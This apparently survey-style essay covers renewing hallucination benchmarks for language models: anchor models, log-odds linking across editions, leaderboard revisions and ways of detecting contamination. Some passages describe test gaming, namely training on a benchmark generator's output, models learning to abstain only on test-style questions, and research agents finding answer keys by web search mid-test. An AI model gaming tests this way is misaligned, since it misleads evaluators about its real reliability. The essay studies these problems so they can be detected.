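Changing the judge can also have a small effect. In the *Apertus 1.5* runs of HalluLens, a different judge changed the rates by two points at most. A designer can measure the effect by having the new judge regrade the archived replies from the old edition. Any change in the rates then comes from the judge, and regrading takes much less work than testing the models again.

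### Three ways to renew a set

The simplest approach is to replace all the questions at once, as Zhang, McKeown and Muresan plan to do every quarter for LiveNewsBench. This removes every old question, but the two editions then share no questions, so any difference in difficulty appears as a sudden change in the hallucination rates.

LiveBench, a reasoning test by White and colleagues, replaces some of its questions each month so that the whole set is new every six months, according to Li and colleagues. That is about a sixth of the questions per month, so successive editions share about five sixths of their questions, editions three months apart share about half, and editions six months apart share none.

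Rolling replacement makes consecutive editions easier to compare because only the replaced questions can change a model's rate. With 600 questions, a hallucination rate of 45% and 100 questions replaced each month, the standard error of the monthly change is about 1.2 points, compared with 2.9 points if all 600 were replaced.

But rolling replacement can make a change in question difficulty look like a trend in a model's performance. Suppose a model gets 30% of the old questions and 36% of the new ones wrong. If all the questions are replaced at once, its rate rises by six points in one month, and readers will suspect that the new questions are harder. If a sixth are replaced each month, its rate rises by one point a month for half a year, and the model seems to be slowly getting worse. A table that lists each model's rate from its release month would also make newer models look slightly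 worse than they are.

The most reliable approach is to run the old models on each new edition. All models then answer the same questions, so nobody has to estimate how much harder the new set is. However, testing 50 models on 5,000 questions means paying for 250,000 replies and their grading, and a model can't be rerun once its developer withdraws it.

News questions also make editions harder to compare, because each new edition covers events further past an old model's training cutoff. The model's hallucination rate would rise over time even if the generator always wrote equally difficult questions.

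### Anchor questions and anchor models

Exam boards have long faced the same problem of comparing scores from different sets of questions. They need several versions of an exam partly because later candidates might otherwise know the questions in advance (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026, *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating*). To compare the scores, a board can give every candidate the same anchor questions. If this year's candidates do as well as last year's on the anchors but worse on the rest, the rest of the exam is probably harder.

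Exam boards that can't reuse any questions may instead rely on other information about the candidates, such as school grades or scores in another subject. This works only if candidates with the same grades would have the same spread of scores on a given version, whichever year they sat the exam. Vařejková and colleagues studied what happens when the other subject's exam has also changed. In their simulations, correcting that exam's scores first reduced the error in the main comparison, especially when scores on the two exams were strongly correlated. Anyone using a general knowledge test to compare models tested on different editions would likewise have to check that the general knowledge test hadn't been revised too.

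Anchor questions must stay in use for a long time, which exposes them to the contamination the test is meant to prevent. If they leak, the error favours new models. Suppose a new model would normally get 30% of both the anchors and the new questions wrong, but gets only 20% of the anchors wrong because it saw some of them in training. The new questions then look ten points harder than the anchors, and the correction wrongly lowers the model's hallucination rate. Designers can check for anchors that suddenly become easier relative to the other questions and drop them.

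The same model can take both editions and serve as the anchor, so no questions need to be reused. Unlike a student, who may do better on a second exam because of practice, a model with fixed weights does not change when it is tested. The model must remain available, which favours open-weight models that the designer can store. The prompt, settings and judge must also stay the same.

#### A worked example

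An old model gets 30% of the questions wrong on edition A and 36% on edition B. A new model takes only edition B and gets 33% wrong. The new model did better than the old one on edition B, which both models took, but comparing its 33% with the old model's 30% on edition A would make it seem to hallucinate more often.

The old model's results show how much harder edition B is, so they can be used to estimate the new model's rate on edition A. The calculation uses odds, meaning the number of wrong answers for each question that the model didn't get wrong:

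1. The old model's odds of a wrong answer are 30:70 (0.429) on edition A and 36:64 (0.563) on edition B. The odds are therefore 1.31 times as high on B.
2. The new model's odds on edition B are 33:67 (0.493).
3. Dividing 0.493 by 1.31 gives 0.375, which corresponds to a rate of 27.3%.

Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because division then becomes subtraction. In this example, the log-odds are 0.27 higher for edition B. A change in difficulty is also a shift in log-odds in the Rasch model.

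Subtracting six percentage points would have given nearly the same answer, 27%. But for a model with a rate of 5% on edition B, subtraction gives an impossible −1%, while adjusting the odds gives 3.9%.

Edition B alone shows that the new model beats the old one, but this calculation is useful for comparing the new model with a third model that took only edition A and is no longer available. The calculation adds uncertainty. If each edition has 1,000 independent questions, the new model's 33% has a standard error of 1.5 points, but the linked 27.3% has one of about 2 points because it also depends on the old model's two rates. If the third model had a rate of 29% on edition A, the gap would be too small to tell which of the two is better.

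#### When the link fails

The calculation assumes that edition B is harder by the same amount for every model. This won't be true if, for example, edition B has more questions about sport and the new model knows a lot about sport. It also won't be true if the old model does worse on edition B only because the questions cover events after its training data ends. The calculation would then count the old model's outdated knowledge as extra difficulty in edition B and make the new model look better than it is.

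Leaked questions from the old edition have a similar effect. Suppose the old model had seen some of edition A's questions in training, and its hallucination rate on that edition would otherwise have been 34% instead of 30%. Most of the apparent increase in difficulty then disappears, and the new model's rate on edition A's scale should be 31%, not 27%. An anchor model should therefore have finished training before either edition became public.

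Abstentions also complicate the comparison, because a harder edition can raise one model's hallucination rate per question and lower another's, so no single shift can describe both. A designer would have to link the abstention rate and the hallucination rate per attempt separately across editions, preferably using several anchor models that differ in how readily they abstain.

#### Links in a chain

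As long as one anchor model remains available, a designer can test it on the latest edition and link that edition directly to the first, however many editions came between. If the anchor becomes unavailable and another model replaces it, the designer must combine two links, one through each model, and their errors accumulate.

With 1,000 questions per edition and a rate near 30%, one link has a standard error of about 2 points. If a different anchor connects each pair of editions and the errors are independent, the combined standard error grows with the square root of the number of links, reaching 4 points after four links and about 7 after twelve. Systematic errors grow faster. If each link makes the newer models look one point too good, the newest models in a monthly test will look twelve points too good after a year.

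Using several overlapping anchor models makes the chain more reliable, because the test doesn't depend on any single model staying available. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, although only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and test had a score. They did this by treating whole tests much as item response theory treats single questions. The same method could place editions of a hallucination test on one scale.

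Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model's abilities. Some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse than predicted on one that uses images. A single number would be even less suitable for hallucination, because a model's rate depends on which facts it has learned and when it abstains.

Editions with rolling replacement need special care in such a network, because two monthly editions that share most of their questions provide little more evidence than one. Lin and Lin tested a related problem by adding copies of the same tests to a similar system. When all tests had equal weight, the copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. Giving similar tests less weight reduced the average to 0.63.

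### A revised test that stretched the scale

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, revised its test of models' time horizons from version 1.0 to 1.1. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Although the test doesn't measure hallucination, its revision shows what can go wrong when a designer changes a test.

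Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the two versions using seven systems with results on both. If the new version had changed every horizon by the same factor, a graph of the new horizons against the old ones on logarithmic scales would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% range of 1.021 to 1.390.

This means the new version stretched the differences between systems. If one system's horizon was four times another's on the old version, the fitted line makes it 5.3 times as long on the new one. Measured progress is also faster. A horizon that doubled every seven months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one, although the systems are the same. Detecting this stretching takes at least two anchor models, because a slope can't be estimated from one.

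Seven systems are also hardly enough. The slope's 95% range barely excludes 1, and leaving out one system at a time gives slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size would reliably detect a slope only if it differed from 1 by at least about 25%. To detect a 10% difference, METR would need around 31 systems with results on both versions, or fewer if the gap between weak and strong systems were wider.

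Costa also compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Here the slope depended heavily on the scale:

| Scale for the scores | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.98 |
| Probit (similar to log-odds) | 1.04 |
| Percentages | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.98 |

Moving from MMLU to MMLU-Pro looks like a simple shift on the log-odds scale, as the worked example assumes. In percentages, a 10-point gap between two models on MMLU becomes a 13-point gap on MMLU-Pro. This mildly supports using log-odds, but six models are too few to rule out a moderate stretch on that scale too. MMLU-Pro is also closer to a new test than a new edition, because it has different questions, more demanding reasoning and different answer options.

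### A hallucination leaderboard that changed almost everything

The software company Vectara runs the leaderboard that Tamber and colleagues compared with human rankings. The leaderboard tests for intrinsic hallucination. Each model summarises a set of articles, and HHEM scores each summary between 0 and 1 for how well it agrees with the article. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of the model's summaries that score below 0.5, so it excludes articles the model did not summarise.

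By 2025, many of the best models had such similar hallucination rates that it was hard to rank them on the leaderboard. Vectara therefore replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones. The old articles had a median length of about 217 words, while the new ones are up to 32,000 tokens long and include legal, medical and technical texts.

The leaderboard's published rates before and after the change look alarming side by side. Bang and colleagues give the old ones as of December 2024, and newer models have since replaced most of those listed here:

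| Old edition | Rate | New edition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.9% | Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.0% | GPT-5 | over 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% |

GPT-5's rate in the table is more than six times GPT-4o's, but the two models were tested on different articles. No model appears on both sides of the table, so readers can't tell from it how much of the increase comes from the articles. Vectara ran many of the old models on the new articles and found much higher rates than before, as it had expected with longer and harder texts. Its announcement gives rates only for the new edition, so readers would have to look up the old results to use those models as anchors.

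Even a complete set of old and new rates would not isolate the effect of the new articles, because Vectara also changed other things. The new prompt forbids inference and limits summaries to a fifth of the article's length. The judge apparently changed from the open version of HHEM to the commercial one. The old edition counted replies of five words or fewer as refusals. That rule would miss the seven-word refusal in the new prompt, so Vectara has presumably changed it too. To separate these effects, Vectara could run a few models on the new articles with the old prompt and have both judges grade the same summaries.

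Adjusting every model's hallucination rate by the same amount might not be enough to make the two editions comparable. Vectara found higher rates for longer articles and for more complex ones, and the change to longer articles would raise rates most for models that handle long texts poorly.

The larger set reduces sampling error. With 1,000 articles, a rate of about 4% has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, so the old edition couldn't reliably separate Llama-3.1-405B from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by their rates alone. With 7,700 articles, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points.

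## Leaks that fresh questions do not stop

Comparing editions is only worthwhile if the questions were new to every model tested. PreciseWikiQA protects against accidental leakage by generating its questions during the evaluation. Bang and colleagues write that this makes it "ungameable", though their criteria for a good benchmark mention only "unintentional" leakage. A developer who wants a better score can still train on the same kind of question, and some leaks happen without bad intent.

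### Training on the generator's output

HalluLens's code, its 44,754 pages and its question generator are all public, so anyone can produce practice questions to train a model. Generating twenty per page would yield about 895,000 questions and cost roughly $1,600 at OKBench's rate per question. The next evaluation would draw on the same pages, so many of its questions would cover facts the model had just been trained on.

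*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes two ways of preparing a model for a test. In "benchleaking", the test's own examples enter the training data. In "benchmaxxing", a developer optimises towards the test without seeing its examples, for instance by writing similar ones or tuning the model to the answer format. Training on questions from a public generator is benchmaxxing, since the next edition of the test doesn't exist yet. But if the generator writes enough practice questions, some will match future test questions almost word for word.

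The usual sign of benchmaxxing is a high score that doesn't carry over to fresh or altered questions. In coding, for example, two recent models lost 13 and 16 points when the tasks changed slightly, although the altered tasks may also have been harder. Fresh questions from the same generator won't reveal benchmaxxing if the model was trained to answer that generator's questions. An evaluator would need a different generator or a different collection of pages to detect it.

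Some of the improvement would be real, since a model that learned a fact from a practice question, such as who relieved General MacArthur, does know it. But the model will be more reliable on the pages covered by the practice questions than elsewhere, so its measured hallucination rate will underestimate its rate on other facts.

Training can also change when a model abstains. If a model gets 200 of 800 attempts wrong and learns from practice to decline 100 of those 200, its error rate per attempt falls from 25% to 14%. That is a real improvement if the model is equally careful with users, but not if it has only learned to be careful with short, HalluLens-style questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls the narrower skill "exam-oriented competence", the ability to produce correct answers under a test's fixed formats and grading rules.

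How much a developer could gain this way on a factual test is unclear, because the evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* comes from coding.

### New claims about old facts

News-based sets have a different weakness, because recent articles often repeat older facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in fact-checking, where a model must decide whether a claim is true. The study compared 491 claims from AVeriTeC, a fixed set whose latest claim dates from October 2020, with 901 claims published between October and December 2025.

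They call a claim contaminated if the model already knows the evidence that human fact-checkers used. This is broader than the usual meaning, because the model need never have seen the claim itself. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The model writes a fact-checking article about the claim from memory.
2. GPT-4o mini extracts the individual pieces of evidence from this article and from the one that human fact-checkers published.
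3. A program pairs the two lists, one piece with one piece, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.

The score for a claim is then:

- contamination score = total similarity of the matched pairs ÷ number of pieces of evidence in the human article

He and colleagues measured similarity in three ways. The first, METEOR, compares words, and they flagged a claim if it scored at least 25%. The other two use small language models to compare meaning, with a threshold of 0.6. To choose that threshold, two people with training in journalism or fact-checking labelled 180 claims, and the team looked for the value that best matched their labels. At 0.6, the two measures agreed with the human labels on only 75.6% and 82.2% of the claims.

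The table shows the average scores on one of the meaning-based measures, and the share of new claims that all three measures flagged:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Score, old claims | Score, new claims | New claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 65.3% | 54.1% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 63.7% | 55.3% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 67.0% | 57.8% | 22.9% |
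| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 65.3% | 57.1% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | unknown | 64.9% | 57.1% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | unknown | 66.6% | 60.4% | 29.3% |

Scores fell by 6 to 11 points from the old claims to the new ones on the two meaning-based measures, and by 3 to 5 points on METEOR. These falls are hard to interpret because two texts on the same subject will usually have some similarity whatever the model knows. The averages for the new claims are also close to the threshold, so a slightly different threshold could change the flagged share considerably.

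GPT-5.2 had the latest stated cutoff but the fewest flagged claims, while GPT-4o mini had more although its training data ended almost two years earlier. If the flagged claims had mostly leaked from late 2025, GPT-5.2 should have had the most. The examples also involve old facts. One claim from November 2025 was about a law that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986, and another from that December was about a town that cancelled its fireworks because of a walrus in 2022.

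Models can also combine old facts to judge a new claim. One claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. Models could reach the fact-checkers' verdict from his year of birth and the minimum age for senators, although someone who is too young to serve could still announce a run.

He and colleagues measured the effect on results by running each model in a fact-checking system with web search. Accuracy was 5 to 11 points higher on a model's flagged claims than on its other claims. On Macro-F1, a score that gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones, the gap reached 11.3 points. The effect on a model's overall score is much smaller because only some claims are flagged. Multiplying each accuracy gap by the share of flagged claims gives 1 to 3 points.

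Even that may include more than memory, because well-documented facts are also easier to look up. The systems tried fewer different lines of search on flagged claims, which could be due to either memory or easier lookup.

Old facts make a model look better than it is when the test measures how well it searches or whether it abstains when it can't know the answer. They do no harm in a test of recall. Filtering them out can leave too few claims for a precise result. Only 154 of the 901 new claims were unflagged for all six models on all three measures, and an accuracy near 50% on 154 claims has a margin of error of about 8 points.

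### Cutoffs that are wrong or unknown

A designer who wants questions from after a model's knowledge cutoff has to know the cutoff date. The claims that He and colleagues collected begin only a month after GPT-5.2's stated cutoff, which leaves little room for error. The researchers had no cutoff date for two of their six models. One of these, Qwen3.5-122B, had the most flagged claims, and the researchers suggest that its training data may extend into the last quarter of 2025. If so, that data could include some of the fact-checks.

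A single cutoff date can also mislead, because a model may have newer data from one source than from another. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimated a separate "effective cutoff" for each source by probing a model with different versions of the same material. These cutoffs often differed drastically from the ones developers reported.

Another method is to ask about dated events and see when the answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that Grok 4 gave good answers about events from early 2021 to late 2024. For later events, the quality of its answers dropped and its refusals rose sharply. Refusals alone would be weak evidence of where the training data ends, since developers can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even if its training data covers them. The drop in quality suggests that the data did end around late 2024.

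Developers may update a model after release, so a cutoff measured in spring may be wrong by autumn. Evaluators can reduce this risk by recording the exact version they tested and leaving several months between the cutoff and the first question.

A wrong cutoff makes the hallucination rate too low if the model's training data included the published edition of the question set. If the model only learned about the event from ordinary news coverage, the score is not inflated because the answer reflects real knowledge, although the question no longer tests what the designer intended.

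### Exposure through use

When an evaluator tests a model through an online service, the provider receives every question and may log it. This hardly matters for a regenerated set that the evaluator uses once, because the provider can already learn what kind of questions to expect from the public code.

A provider's log of the questions matters more when an evaluator reuses an edition, because the provider could answer the logged questions with a better model or by hand and train on the results. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened. The log normally lacks the gold answers, but it will include them if the judge also runs on a provider's servers. Evaluators can avoid this by running a judge such as Llama-3.1-70B on their own computers.

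Training on logged questions and answers lowers the measured rate on that edition just as training on a published test does.

### Answers found during the test

A model with web search can look up the test, whatever its training data contains. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* by running Tongyi DeepResearch, a system that searches the web over many steps, on six public sets of medical questions. Sometimes the system found only a site that hosts such tests, or a page with the question but no answer. In other cases it found the question with its answer.

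The last column below leaves out the questions for which the system found the answer. It follows by arithmetic from the published results:

| Test | Questions with answer found | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 87.3% | 84.7% |
| MMLU (medical) | 7.7% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
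| Humanity's Last Exam (medical) | 2.0% | 24.8% | 23.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 40.6% | 40.3% |

Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to come from comparing all questions with those for which no test-hosting site appeared in the search results. But the system found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, and leaving those out lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. Finding a test-hosting site is weak evidence of cheating on its own, since accuracy on two of the tests was lower when the system found one.

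Finding the answer usually helped a lot. On MedMCQA, the system was right 19% of the time just before it found the answer and 79% just after, though the first figure is low partly because having no answer yet counted as wrong. On MedXpertQA, the system still got 6 of 23 questions wrong after finding the answer. Some websites list the options in a different order, which can mislead a model that copies the letter.

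Frequent exposure to leaked answers doesn't necessarily raise a score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. Its accuracy was 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much.

When models can search the web, a regenerated set is safe as long as nobody posts the questions before the test ends, but a published edition is unsafe whatever the model's training cutoff. In a news test, the model is supposed to find the source article but not the test's answer key. Checking which it found requires a record of the pages it opened, and commercial systems often provide only part of that record. Wang and colleagues recommend testing all models on a closed collection of documents, which would also give them the same search conditions.

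### Keeping most of the questions private

A designer can also keep one set of questions for years and hide most of it. The testing company Artificial Analysis made AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The company has published 10% of them and keeps the other 5,400 private.

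As long as the questions stay the same, models tested in different years can be compared directly, without anchors. But Jackson and colleagues also say they can keep updating the questions with recent data, and any update would reintroduce the problem of comparing editions.

Outsiders have to trust the company about the private questions. They can check the public questions for wrong gold answers and treat the public questions as a sample of the rest. The paper gives no error rate for the gold answers.

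Private questions can also be exposed to the companies whose models they test. Artificial Analysis tried every question on models from many developers to make sure the set was hard enough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the replies, using a prompt that includes the question and the gold answer. Proprietary models from two of the tested companies have processed the full set with the answers. Nothing suggests that either company has trained on it, but preventing this depends on their conduct as well as on Artificial Analysis's.

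The published "hallucination rate" of AA-Omniscience also needs care, because it has an unusual denominator:

- AA-Omniscience hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly, including partly correct answers and abstentions

In the November 2025 results, which cover models that have since been replaced by newer ones, this rate was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5 at its high setting. Haiku answered 16% of all questions correctly and about 22% wrongly, while GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and about 49% wrongly. Ignoring partly correct answers, 58% of Haiku's attempted answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku does better on the published measure because it abstained far more often.

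### Documents about invented facts

Prior exposure is impossible if the facts are invented for the test. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes RIKER, which starts with a database of fictional people, companies and contracts. A program fills in templates from the database to produce leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same people appear in all three types of document, so a question can require information from several documents. The program takes the gold answers from the database and grades replies by fixed rules, without a judge.

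About a tenth of the questions ask for information that isn't in the documents, such as the rent of a tenant who doesn't exist or the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause, so any specific answer is invented. Models that are good at finding facts can still do badly on these questions. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, Qwen3-Next-80B answered 88.6% of all questions correctly but invented an answer to 40.9% of those about missing information.

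That second figure is unreliable because the smallest test has 110 questions, only about 11 of which ask about missing information, and Roig used the same questions in all eight runs. With four times as much text and a new set of questions, the model's rate fell to 9.6%, although longer documents made most tasks harder. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Overall accuracy was more stable. When Roig generated four collections of documents with the same settings, the best models' scores varied by less than 2%.

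RIKER measures whether a model reads supplied documents faithfully, so the errors it catches are intrinsic hallucinations. A model could score perfectly and still invent facts about history when it has no document to consult. Roig claims only that a system that fails on these documents will also fail on real ones. Filling the documents with fictional facts doesn't prevent training for the benchmark, because a developer with the templates could generate any number of practice documents.

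### Checks an evaluator can run

The most obvious check for leaks is to compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its cutoff, but a drop can have other causes. In a test without search, accuracy should fall after the cutoff even without a leak, and the topics or difficulty of the questions may also have changed. He et al. cite three earlier fact-checking studies with conflicting results. One found lower scores after the cutoff, another found no abrupt drop, and the third found a decline for only some claims. He et al. instead compared flagged and unflagged claims from the same months, which removes the effect of time.

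For questions about old facts, comparing editions is more informative. Suppose a new model gets 20% wrong on an edition published before its cutoff and 27% wrong on a newly written one. An older model, trained before either edition existed, gets 30% and 32% wrong. The older model's results suggest that the new questions are slightly harder, but the new model's error rate rose five points more, which suggests that the first edition leaked. With 1,000 questions per edition, the standard error of that five-point difference could be as high as 2.8 points, so the difference might be due to chance. With 5,000 questions per edition, the same difference would be fairly convincing.

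For a better check, the evaluator can split a new batch of generated questions at random, use one half and store the other offline. The two halves then differ in difficulty only by chance. If a later model does clearly better on the used half than on the stored half, exposure is the likely reason. With 2,500 questions in each half and error rates near 27%, chance will rarely produce a gap of more than 2.5 points. Running this test also exposes the stored half, unless the evaluator runs the model on a private computer.

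AA-Omniscience allows a similar comparison between its public and private questions. Artificial Analysis chose the public ones so that models would score about the same on both parts, so a gap that appears in later models could be a sign that the public questions leaked. Because there are only 600 public questions, the gap would have to exceed about 4 points to stand out from sampling noise for a model with an error rate near 50%.

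None of these comparisons can detect training on the generator's output, because such training raises scores equally on used and unused questions. To check for it, an evaluator could use a different generator to write a small set of questions from other pages. If one model scores much lower on this set than on the original, while similar models score about the same on both, it was probably trained on the original generator's output.

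Since every check can miss a leak, evaluators should also retire questions after use. For hosted models, the safest rule is to use each edition for only one round of testing and to test all models at about the same time. The evaluator can then publish the questions for others to check. The retired edition remains useful for testing models that finished training before its first use, but not newer ones.
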